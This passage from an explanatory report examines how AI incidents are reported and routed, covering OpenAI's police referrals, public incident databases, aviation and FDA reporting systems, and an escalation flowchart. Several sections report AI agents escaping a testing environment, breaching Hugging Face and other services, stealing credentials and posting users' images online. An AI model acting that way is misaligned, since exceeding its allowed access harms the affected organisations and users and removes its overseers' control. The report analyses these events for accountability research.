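| Child-safety reports | January to June 2026 | 126,597 | A US clearinghouse, which passes them to the police |
| Emergency requests for user data | January to June 2026 | 28 | OpenAI, from governments |
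| Government requests for the content of conversations | January to June 2026 | 146 | OpenAI, from governments |

The last three rows come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* shows that emergency requests rose from 10 in the previous six months, and that OpenAI disclosed data for only one of those 10.

Child-safety reports are far more numerous partly because they follow a fixed route. US companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews the reports and sends them to the police, as OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* describes. The company does not have to decide which police force to call or whether an attack is imminent. The same system would not easily work for violent conversations, which usually need more interpretation than an illegal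 image. The number of child-safety reports also overstates the number of people involved, because OpenAI may file several reports about one user.

### Whether to lower the threshold

The argument for a lower threshold is that a warning does little harm compared with a massacre. Police may know things that a reviewer in San Francisco does not, such as whether the user has access to guns or has threatened a classmate. The reviewer sees only text, and someone planning an attack has no reason to mention the date. Requiring signs of imminence also excludes people who plan slowly. The Tumbler Ridge attack came eight months after the ban, so even a reviewer who judged imminence perfectly might not have called the police in June.

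The main objection to referring users to the police is false alarms, which are hard to avoid when a company is looking for something extremely rare. Harmless people, such as novelists and people who are frightened, also write about violence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 300 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. A review process that catches 90 of the 100, and is wrong about only one in every 100,000 other users, would still refer about 3,000 harmless people to the police. Only about one referral in 34 would concern a real attacker.

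A mistaken referral can do serious harm, and even a justified one can be incomplete. To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI cited a news report about a farmer in Brazil. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal if the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the exchange as fiction. Sending them would reveal more of a private conversation, but once a company decides to report someone, it seems fairer to include enough context for an investigator to judge what the person meant. The dates imply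 an arrest around 20 June, so this referral came too early to be one of the 200 in the third quarter.

Surveillance is another concern. People tell chatbots about their anger and their illnesses, and some may stop if they think a reviewer could send their words to the police. Someone planning an attack could switch to a downloaded model that no company monitors. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in the Epoch Times, argues that unclear duties combined with fines of up to 3% of global revenue would give companies strong incentives to protect themselves even when that harms users. Its concern about vague rules is reasonable, because a company that faces a large fine for missing an attacker but none for reporting a harmless user will tend to report too many people.

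The worry about overloading the police is less convincing at present. Two hundred referrals a quarter is about 15 a week worldwide, which leaves room for a somewhat lower referral threshold. Overload would become a serious problem if every developer reported every ban for violence to the police, especially in a small town with few officers.

On the evidence available, OpenAI was right to drop the expectation that a user specify a target, method and time. Going much further is harder to justify without knowing how many of the 200 referrals were useful. OpenAI has promised a safety report in early 2027 but, as Rijo notes, has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of bans. Police forces could help by telling the company what became of each tip, because otherwise its reviewers have little chance to learn from their mistakes.

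Some interventions do not involve the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under the changes OpenAI announced in October, ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation in which someone fixates on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents with linked accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may be better placed than a police officer to judge whether a teenager is in trouble, and can act on a weaker signal. But the alert only reaches parents who have already linked accounts, and it could endanger a parent if the teenager is angry at them.

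## What incident databases show about who is told

Four public databases collect reports of harm from AI: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), the AIAAIC Repository and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. They show what kinds of harm have become public and who was involved. They are much less useful for finding out who alerted whom, because nearly everything in them was public before it was added.

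### How the databases collect and merge reports

| Database | Where reports come from | Who sorts them | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Public documents, mostly news stories, that anyone can submit | Human editors, with some help from software | Incident numbers up to at least 1828 in mid-November 2026 |
| AIM | News articles that software gathers automatically | Language models | About 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026 |
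| AIAAIC Repository | Mainly news stories; anyone can submit | Human editors | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AIID | MIT, using its own risk and severity categories | No separate collection |

In the AI Incident Database, a report is a document, such as a news story, and an incident is the event it describes. Under its guide, editors should add a later source about the same event to the existing incident, and software helps them by suggesting similar incidents. McGregor, who founded the database, counted 6,173 reports in May 2026. The database names only two incident editors and credits one of them, Daniel Atherton, with 3,336 report contributions, so its coverage depends heavily on what one person has time to read.

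The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes AIM as almost fully automatic. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models classify each group as an incident (actual harm), a hazard (potential harm) or neither. They then classify the articles individually, and the most common label becomes the final one. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write a summary and fill in details such as the type of harm. To avoid duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model judges whether the new event belongs with any of them. AIM adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to end up as a separate event.

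The definition of an incident used by AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), which Sidhu and colleagues quote, includes events that only might cause harm, but they must be public to count. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* classifies the AIID's incidents by risk and severity, and directs anyone with a new report to the AIID. Because the tracker uses the AIID's incidents, finding the same pattern in both the tracker and the AIID does not confirm it independently.

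### What public sources leave out

Some entries start with an organisation's own notice rather than a journalist's report. In mid-November 2026 the AI Incident Database's home page showed five recent reports, and four of them were such notices, including a New York medical centre's message to patients about unauthorised use of their data in a research study and a Japanese city's announcement that it had suspended a driverless bus. These notices are themselves alerts, but they are public. If a developer privately warns a rival about a jailbreak, or tells the owner of a leaked password to cancel it, the databases have nothing to collect. Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Message Incoming* that the AIID and AIM probably hold a small fraction of all incidents, and considered the databases better suited to public accountability than to government use.

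Near misses are especially likely to go unrecorded. The AIID accepts them in principle, but in the invented hospital case the pharmacist stopped the tenfold overdose, so no newspaper would have heard about it. The AIID also lets people submit a "variant" of a known incident, with the same causes, harms and AI system, even if the new case hasn't been reported elsewhere. The hospital could use this option only if an earlier overdose from the same assistant had already become public.

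Editors' interests also affect what the databases contain. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AIID added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with 108 in the three months to the end of January. At least 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, because reports of faked election videos there led Atherton to search older local coverage. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. His search made incidents that only the local press had covered easier for outsiders to find, but it also means that a rise in the total may reflect an editor's research.

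The larger total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) has a different problem, since many of its hazards are not events. AIM listed nine entries for 2 December 2026, and six were hazards. Five of those six were mainly about warnings or advice from public figures and agencies, such as Elon Musk's remarks about human extinction and the Greek prime minister's talk to students about deepfakes. None of the five called for an alert. The OECD itself calls AIM a monitor of "media discourse", and its study of trends describes changes in media coverage.

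### What an entry records about an alert

The AIID has fields for the developer, the deployer and the harmed party, who are the people an alert would normally need to reach. Editors can also tag a report as a response. But the database has no field for when each party learned of the incident, who told them or through what channel. That information appears, if at all, in the text. For example, the Medical Chamber of Slovenia wrote that it had notified a consumer and health inspectorate, the medicines agency and the police about a faked video of a surgeon. Without a field for such details, a researcher can't easily find every incident in which someone told the police.

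Even a careful entry can leave out a lot. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* collects 12 reports on the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the notes, the editor records that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI named its models on 21 July, but doesn't mention that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials on 20 July, or that it reported to the EU's AI Office. The entry lists OpenAI and Hugging Face as the harmed parties but omits the customer of Modal whose application the agents also entered, although one of the 12 reports is about that customer. Someone using the entry to work out who needed an alert would therefore miss that customer.

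The date of an incident's first public report shows the latest point at which somebody outside the company knew, but a particular victim may have heard earlier, later or never. Counting the days from the incident to that report can therefore overestimate or underestimate how long a victim waited to be told. For the breach of Australia's Medicare portal, the count is 97 days, which is two weeks too long because the government had OpenAI's email after 83. The count also cannot separate the time OpenAI took to notice the breach from the time it then waited. For the German wiki, the count is too short, because the man who hosted the site had still not heard from OpenAI five days after the story became public.

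Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, conclude that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable in incident reporting. Better forms could still collect more than news stories do. There are two prominent proposals for what a report should contain:

- The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it pays particular attention to how an organisation was using the system, how autonomous the system was and whether several systems interacted. It asks whether the AI directly caused the harm or contributed to it, and which groups the harm affected.
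- CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes standard components for mandatory reports. They include the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. CSET also wants to know whether the harm can be remedied.

Both would help a recipient with triage, because they describe the harm and its possible causes in more detail than a typical news story, but neither seems designed to trace the alert. Sidhu and colleagues compare the two with the European Commission's templates and discuss dates, systems, causes and impacts, but they mention no field for who told whom. The Commission's form comes closest because it records when the incident began and when someone detected it, which is enough to calculate the detection delay. A log of each message's sender, recipient, date and channel would supply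 most of the missing information. The sender could mark uncertain dates as estimated, as Sidhu and colleagues describe for the incident timeline.

Such a log would still depend on the honesty of whoever filled it in. CSET recommends an independent investigative agency to find information that is not apparent when a report arrives. In the Medicare case, such an agency could have checked OpenAI's account of when it noticed the breach.

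### One breach, several entries

The AIID treats the Hugging Face breach as one incident. AIM has at least four entries for it:

- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* covers the original news and is labelled an incident.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* is also labelled an incident. It adds the four other services whose accounts the agents entered.
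- OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation*, another incident, combines the breach with events involving Meta and Anthropic and an investigation by the state of Alabama.
- OECD's *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face* is labelled a hazard. Its summary describes a breach that disrupted Hugging Face's work, but the explanation below states that no harm has occurred.

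The four-day limit probably caused much of this splitting, because news coverage of the breach continued for months. The last entry looks more like a model error that mixed up an article about a new product feature with the breach.

Counting AIM's entries would give three incidents and a hazard for a single breach. Dividing the total by four would not correct this, because a minor event may have only one entry. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 events occur in a month, and that the ten most newsworthy get four entries each while the others get one. The database then has 130 entries, and those ten events account for 31% of them instead of 10%. A company that attracts a lot of press attention would look more dangerous than it is. The total could also rise from one month to the next just because journalists covered a story for longer. The entry that combines events at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic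 could instead lead to an undercount of separate incidents.

The automatic explanations need similar caution. In the entry for the original news story, the model classified the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which EU law requires companies to report within two days. Fischer and Presta argued that the breach didn't disrupt any critical infrastructure. A language model generated the label from news stories, so a regulator shouldn't rely on it to decide whether a company reported on time.

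Human editors also have to decide where an incident begins and ends. The AIID has a single entry for 53 instances in which OpenAI's agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites. A single entry makes sense for recording one kind of failure, but many users may need to hear about their images. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, asking whether a recurring failure should count once or many times and how to count harm spread across many people. Recording the number of people who need an alert separately from the number of incidents would help with routing.

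### What the recorded responses reveal

The most relevant study of these records is *From Incidents to Insights*, by Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025). They downloaded the AIID in March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, and classified every incident by whether the developer and deployer were known and by who was harmed. They then read all 638 reports about the 48 incidents that editors had tagged with at least one response.

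The AIID defines a response as an official public statement about an incident from an organisation allegedly responsible for the AI system. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five fitted the definition. None appeared to have come to the database directly from a developer or deployer. The other 158 were mostly reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or companies' replies to journalists or regulators. Many of those replies blamed a supplier or the user. Even the five official statements, such as Microsoft's blog post about its offensive chatbot Tay, contained too little technical detail for other developers to learn much.

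Editors also applied the response tag loosely in the Hugging Face entry. They tagged three of its 12 reports as responses, including Hugging Face's own disclosure. Hugging Face was the victim, so its disclosure is an alert from an affected third party, but the tag makes it look like a reply from the company responsible.

Richards and colleagues also found that a response was no more likely when it was clear who was responsible. The same organisation had built and deployed the system in about 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of incidents with responses. Incidents in which both the developer and the deployer were unknown, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of all incidents in the database and 29% of those with responses.

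The first of these differences could easily be chance, since it amounts to 16 cases out of 48 where one would expect about 22. The second is larger but partly reflects the tagging. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, editors can record only other people's reactions. This difference shows that anonymous deepfakes provoke a public outcry, but not that an alert reached someone who could stop them.

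A few heavily reported cases show how an alert spread. In the summer of 2023, students at a New Jersey high school circulated AI-generated nude images of their classmates. The school learned of this in October. A parent wrote to other parents to demand a stronger response, and the police opened an investigation but had no images to examine. A student and her mother later took the matter to lawmakers. Richards and colleagues could trace these events because the people involved spoke publicly. They found far less information about wrongful arrests and other harm from governments' use of AI, although the responsible agency was usually known.

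The paper's tentative finding that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users is plausible. Microsoft answered the complaints about Tay with a blog post, but began an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed another organisation. A company like Hugging Face has security staff and business contacts that an individual user doesn't. However, the evidence is a handful of public cases, which would not include private apologies or warnings to users.

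### Whether entries reach anyone who can act

None of the four databases appears to routinely send new entries to the developer or to an authority. The AIID comes closest, because it invites responses from the organisations named in an incident and lets anyone with an account subscribe to notices of new incidents. A developer's security team could subscribe, and the EU's code of practice already points its signatories to incident databases. But this relies on someone at the company choosing to look, and there is no requirement to acknowledge a notice.

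By then it is usually too late to contain the original incident, but an entry could still help another organisation avoid a similar one. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes how Trustible, a company that sponsors the AIID, uses the database this way. Its software writes a short statement of what the AI in each past incident was for, does the same for the tools its customers use, and then looks for similar purposes. A hospital with a dosing assistant could learn about another assistant's error even if the two products used different models.

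This is a sensible way to warn other deployers, whom the reporting laws largely leave out. It is unclear from the article whether any customer has changed or withdrawn a tool because of a match. Kornilova and colleagues caution that the lack of a matching incident doesn't mean there is no risk, because the database is skewed towards events that attracted press or academic attention.

The AIID's founder had hoped that companies and governments would contribute their own records to a shared system. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that after eight years, this has not happened in the way he wanted. He thinks the main obstacle for companies is liability, the same worry that Hoefer raised about reports to governments. Many companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain much of the same information but sound less alarming.

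McGregor recommends that governments begin by collecting reports of AI security incidents, because they already have ways to share security data and companies object less. That would be easier than registering all harm. It would probably capture the next break-in by an AI agent, but it would not at first cover incidents such as a model confusing two units of measurement.

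## What reporting systems in other industries suggest

Airlines, hospitals and drug makers have reported accidents and near misses for decades, and their experience shows which channels people use and what it takes to read the reports. Wei and Heim sought lessons for AI from nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, medicines, cybersecurity, dams, railways, workplace safety and healthcare. They used earlier articles to find industries with well-established reporting, then chose particular systems within each to classify. The study leaves out industries where reporting never took hold, so it is better evidence of what established systems have in common than of why they work.

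Wei and Heim describe each system by seven design choices:

- whether its goal is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable
- who sends reports and who receives them
- whether it covers safety, violations of rights or security
- how far a danger must have developed, from a hazard through a near miss to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are named, confidential or anonymous
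- what the recipient does next, such as sharing the information, ordering an audit or taking regulatory action

A reporting system's goal tends to determine several of its other design choices. Few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because people who expect a fine are unlikely to volunteer their mistakes. Regulators therefore usually run the mandatory systems, while agencies without enforcement powers often run the voluntary ones. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want many reports if the reports could make it look bad. On this view, an AI safety institute's lack of enforcement powers could help it collect reports of near misses, although it would still have to pass them to someone who can act on them.

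Wei and Heim cite a study in which laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10%, possibly because companies took more care. But companies exploit gaps in the rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers facing unclear rules told the US road-safety regulator that certain faults had nothing to do with safety, and one later recalled cars for those same faults. Terms such as "serious incident" leave similar room for argument in AI laws.

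A mandatory system limited to serious harm also misses most incidents. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Most industries collect near-miss reports through voluntary systems, and researchers broadly agree that people should not be punished for reporting their own near misses.

People also tend to report a problem to whoever is closest. In a European Commission poll, consumers with a faulty product told the shop or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. A hospital with a faulty AI assistant would probably call the vendor first, and the alert might not reach anyone else.

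### How US aviation handles confidential reports

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

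Among AI developers, the Frontier Model Forum's agreement provides such a channel for its members, but aviation's solution was open to the whole industry.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and licenses pilots, began a reporting programme in 1975. It recognised that its power to punish would discourage people from using the programme, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains, so it asked NASA to act as a neutral third party. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out what happens to a report:

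1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic, flight attendant or other worker describes what happened, online or on paper.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience screen the report within five working days and decide how to handle it.
3. If they see a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can fix it, leaving out anything that could identify the reporter. Time-critical hazards go out as "alert bulletins" and less urgent ones as "For Your Information" notices. NASA also discusses some of them in a monthly call with the FAA and others.
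4. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
5. NASA sends the part of the form with the reporter's name back as proof of reporting. It publishes the fully analysed reports without identifying details and destroys the originals.

In 2023, for example, NASA passed the FAA a report that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for circling near the same navigation beacon. NASA could not order a correction itself, but the FAA confirmed the discrepancy, said it was telling the Chicago control centre and expected to correct the charts by October.

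According to a NASA presentation (2021), the FAA is not allowed to use a qualifying report to discipline anyone. People who report also get some protection if the FAA learns of their mistake in another way. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold. The violation must have been unintentional. It must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years, and the pilot must have sent NASA a report within 10 days. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report promptly even though reporting is voluntary.

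ASRS would be too slow for reporting an AI agent that is still inside someone's server. Its screening target allows about a week for someone to pick up a report, much longer than the 35 hours that OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal went unread. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a better model for emergencies. Wei and Heim describe it as a single point of contact that takes reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and sends each report to the relevant agency.

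People may not take part in a reporting system even when a neutral body receives the reports. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of 800 US railroad companies had joined when government auditors reported in 2022, and some companies withdrew because they thought it ineffective. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing, describes a likely reason. Railway workers get their protection through agreements between their employers and the rail regulator, whereas the FAA's policy covers pilots whoever employs them. Protection for AI workers would have the same weakness if it depended on their company signing up.

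### How reports about medicines reach a regulator

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) both regulates medicines and medical devices and receives reports about them. Patients, relatives and health professionals can report problems voluntarily through the MedWatch programme, while drug companies must report them by law, according to FDA's *Drug Safety Priorities Fiscal Year 2023* (2024). Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 90% of MedWatch reports come from device manufacturers, which report because the law requires it.

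FDA staff look for safety signals, which are signs of a new risk from a medicine or new information about a known risk. After investigating a signal, they may change the prescribing information, warn the public or require the company to run a study. They can also require special safety measures for using the medicine or, rarely, ask the company to withdraw it.

One signal in 2023 concerned naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses. Someone had tried to give it with a syringe that had no needle. The FDA made the manufacturer print "Needle not included" on the carton. The medicine was fine, so testing it alone would not have revealed the problem. AI developers have the same difficulty when a model works as designed but people misunderstand the product built on it.

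The FDA can act on a report without persuading another agency to do so, but reports can still get lost inside it. Until 2026 the FDA spread them across seven databases, and its commissioner, Marty Makary, said this had created "blind spots". If an AI assistant had recommended ten times the right dose at two hospitals, one might have reported a medication error and the other a faulty device. Those reports would have gone into different databases, and someone searching only one database would have found only one of them. The FDA began moving all its reports into a single system in 2026 and now plans to publish them in real time instead of quarterly.

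### What it costs to read the reports

| | Aviation reports to NASA | Reports to the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Power to correct the problem | None | Can require changes to products' labels and request withdrawals |
| Reports received | 106,087 in 2023 | About 6 million a year for all products |
| Published cost | About $3 million a year for the processing contract | About $37 million a year to run the seven old databases |
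| What followed | More than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports since 1976 | 98 safety signals about medicines reviewed in the 2023 fiscal year |

NASA's contract costs about $24 for each of the 126,000 aviation reports it expected to receive in a year, and nearly all of that pays for labour. In 2023 NASA received 408 reports per working day. If two analysts each spent five minutes on every report, the first screening alone would take 68 hours of work a day, enough to occupy eight or nine people full time. Airlines have made collection cheaper by forwarding their own employees' safety reports, which account for about 85% of the expected total, but someone at NASA still has to read them.

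NASA has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. The FDA's 98 signals about medicines came from a database that was already receiving more than two million reports a year when the FDA published *Drug Safety Priorities 2019*. Many reports can contribute to one signal, and researchers use the rest to study trends, but a reporting office must still expect to read a large number of reports for each problem it passes on.

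Funding for a reporting system may not keep up with the number of reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early days and averaged 8,841 a month in 2023. Its director said in an older InvestigateWest article that funding had been flat since 1997. At the time of the article, about ten part-time experts reviewed every report within three days but fully processed only 20% of them.

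The US road-safety regulator shows how alerts can be missed when too few people read them. In 2015 its defects office had eight people to screen complaints, four to analyse early-warning data and 16 investigators, according to Automotive Fleet's *Audit Report Critical of Fed Safety Investigations*. Screeners set aside 90% of consumer complaints, according to *Detailed Points on DOT Inspector General Report*, a summary of the audit by the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group. They overlooked complaints about the ignition switches in General Motors cars that had reached the office as early as 2003, although some described the fault well.

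An AI reporting office would probably need more money per report than NASA does, because an analyst may need logs and the developer's help to understand an AI fault, while a misleading chart is fairly easy to check. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They think the benefits are likely to be far greater, given how much cyber incidents cost.

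### The case for combining three channels

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, CSET, 2024) proposes three kinds of reporting for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Individuals and organisations could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public, journalists and watchdog groups would have their own accessible channel.

Dixon and Frase argue that no single kind of incident reporting is adequate alone. US healthcare relied on voluntary reporting and differing state schemes, which missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. In cybersecurity, the US government moved towards mandatory reporting after relying on standards and other non-binding measures. To keep the data comparable, Dixon and Frase want one federal authority to set minimum requirements that other agencies could adapt. CSET also recommends independent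 investigators, who would work like the boards that examine transport accidents.

In the hospital example, this would let the pharmacist report the near miss even if the vendor had no duty to report it. Aviation gives some idea of how much extra channels add. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that the FAA learned of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that the FAA had already received from elsewhere. This modest gain would probably be larger for AI, where knowledge of a failure is more scattered.

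Additional channels can also create duplicate work. Wei and Heim count at least 45 federal requirements for reporting cyber incidents across 22 agencies. Dixon and Frase's common format would help reduce this duplication, but their proposal covers only reports to independent outside bodies and leaves out complaints to companies. If a vendor's setting had caused the hospital's dosing error, a report to a federal agency would help only once the agency passed it on to the vendor.

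Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, also favour mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. They would at first require reports of only a few severe types of event, then add more as the agency learned what it was missing. Bommasani and colleagues recommend much the same in the California report, but this is not independent support, because three of the four people who wrote Gailmard's paper also worked on that report. Both groups warn that reporting systems still miss many events. Bommasani's group points to low compliance even where reporting is compulsory, for example with reactions to vaccines.

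### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A pilot and a NASA analyst can both use established names for an aircraft, a runway or a navigation beacon. AI has no settled list of components or faults, so two hospitals might describe the same failure so differently that nobody would connect their reports. A pharmacist can read a medicine's name on the box but may not know which company's model an AI assistant uses. The vendor may have changed the model or its settings by the time anyone investigates.

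NASA's approach to confidentiality is harder to copy for AI incidents, because an analyst may need the exact time and wording of a request to reproduce a fault, and those details could identify the person who reported it. Removing the company's name may not hide its identity either, because only a few developers build the most capable models.

The FAA can also suspend pilots' licences, so its promise not to punish those who report incidents is valuable to them. Such a promise would matter less to AI engineers, who have no such licence and are more likely to fear losing their jobs, and to their employers, who are more likely to fear lawsuits. Wei and Heim add that AI companies compete in ways that may discourage sharing, and that their staff have virtually no labour unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes. They doubt that AI developers would join a voluntary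 system as readily as aviation did.

One AI model can fail in thousands of products at once, much as a bad drug can injure patients in many hospitals. This is a strong reason to collect reports centrally, because each organization may see only one case while a central analyst could see twenty. But the analyst would have to know that the twenty cases came from products that used the same model. Gailmard and colleagues point out that the analyst would also need to know how widely people used the model, because twenty reports could mean that it is dangerous or just that it is popular. An alert may also need to go to developers whose products nobody has complained about, as with the jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots.

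The main reply to these objections is that older industries also started without much of what they have now. Gailmard and colleagues recount how more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 but didn't require companies to report bad reactions until 1962. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, also came after a disaster, the Morris worm of 1988. In both cases, people began collecting reports before they fully understood what could go wrong.

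This answers the worry about terminology well, because analysts can improve their categories as reports arrive, but it is less convincing about trust. When NASA began taking reports in 1976, the FAA already had the power over pilots that made its offer of protection worthwhile. The railway system also had NASA as a neutral host and dealt with a well-understood technology, but most companies still stayed out.

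The missing model name is easier to deal with. The pharmacist can report the product, the time and what the assistant recommended. The vendor knows whose model it bought and could add that if someone asks or the law requires it.

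## Proposals for better routing, tested on scenarios and real cases

Few proposals for improving AI alerts come with a test. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It proposes a flowchart for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then applies it to ten documented incidents to see where it fails. Most of the team belonged to a research taskforce at the nonprofit Arcadia Impact.

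### Eight questions and three outcomes

The person assessing an incident answers eight questions in order and stops when one settles the outcome. The outcome "escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response. "Alert", which has a narrower meaning here than usual, means other countries should receive information or help. "Discard" means the incident needs no international response, although the developer or a national authority may still need to act.

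1. Was AI a cause of the incident? If the assessor is fairly sure that it was not, the outcome is discard. An uncertain case stays open while someone looks for evidence.
2. Is the AI system in scope? Some laws leave out military systems, for example.
3. Has an immediate trigger occurred? There are three: a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; someone has taken the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment; or the developer lacks a confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down the system. Any one of them means escalate.
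4. Does the incident belong to a pattern? If it shares a root cause with a recent incident, the assessor adds up the harm and treats them as one. "Recent" means about 30 days for a shared technical cause such as the same model, 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models.
5. Has harm occurred, and how severe is it on a five-level scale? Level 4 or 5 means escalate.
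6. Is the harm crossing borders? Confirmed harm in two or more countries means escalate. So does harm that is still spreading across a border, if it is irreversible or if containing it takes action abroad. Other harm that is spreading across a border means alert.
7. Does irreversible harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, the outcome is escalate.
8. Was it a near miss? The outcome is alert if the averted event would have reached Level 4 or 5 and the same failure could affect other developers or countries. Anything else is discard.

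The five levels are negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Minor harm is limited and easy to repair, substantial harm needs intervention, and severe harm may be long-lasting.

The immediate triggers are modeled on the World Health Organization's list of diseases, such as smallpox, that a country must report however few people are ill. Gomez and colleagues reserve them for events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. For example, a developer may know that its model explained how to make a nerve agent but never learn what the user did next.

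The researchers measure irreversible harm with a number D, from 0 to 1, which is the share of the change that nobody can undo. The assessor estimates D separately for stopping the harmful process, regaining control of the system, restoring its technical state and restoring the society around it. If nobody can regain control, D is 1 for the technical and social state as well. The true value is rarely clear at first, so assessors use the highest value that fits the first report during triage. D would be near 0 for a stolen password that its owner can cancel, but could be near 1 for stolen model weights, because the thieves can keep copying them.

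### How the flowchart handled ten incidents

For each incident, the researchers asked whether the flowchart would have led to escalation, at which question, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied some of the facts to see when the outcome would change. The outcome was "escalate" for five incidents, "alert" for two and "discard" for three.

It worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 reached Level 4 because the researchers judged that it had compromised critical infrastructure in several countries. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was classed as "discard" because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. If an AI model had helped make the ricin, the plot would have met an immediate trigger.

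The near-miss question also proved useful. In January 2026, security researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, some of which could have let an attacker take over agents with permission to spend money. Moltbook secured the database within hours, so the harm was small. The outcome was still "alert" because other platforms could have a similar weakness.

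The researchers classified the Tumbler Ridge shooting as "discard" because they treated ChatGPT as a way OpenAI might have detected the danger, not as a cause of the attack. They noted that the case would go through the full assessment if the AI had encouraged the attacker, which news reports have since alleged. An outsider would therefore have needed the conversations, which OpenAI held, to judge the case correctly.

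Harm that builds up from many small events was much harder to assess. Users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might be Level 2 or 3. In their detailed walkthrough, the researchers rated the images collectively at Level 3 and escalated the case because it had spread to at least 12 jurisdictions. Elsewhere in the paper, they rated the collective harm at Level 4 or 5. If one team can score the same incident in two ways, an official and a company lawyer could easily disagree about a new one.

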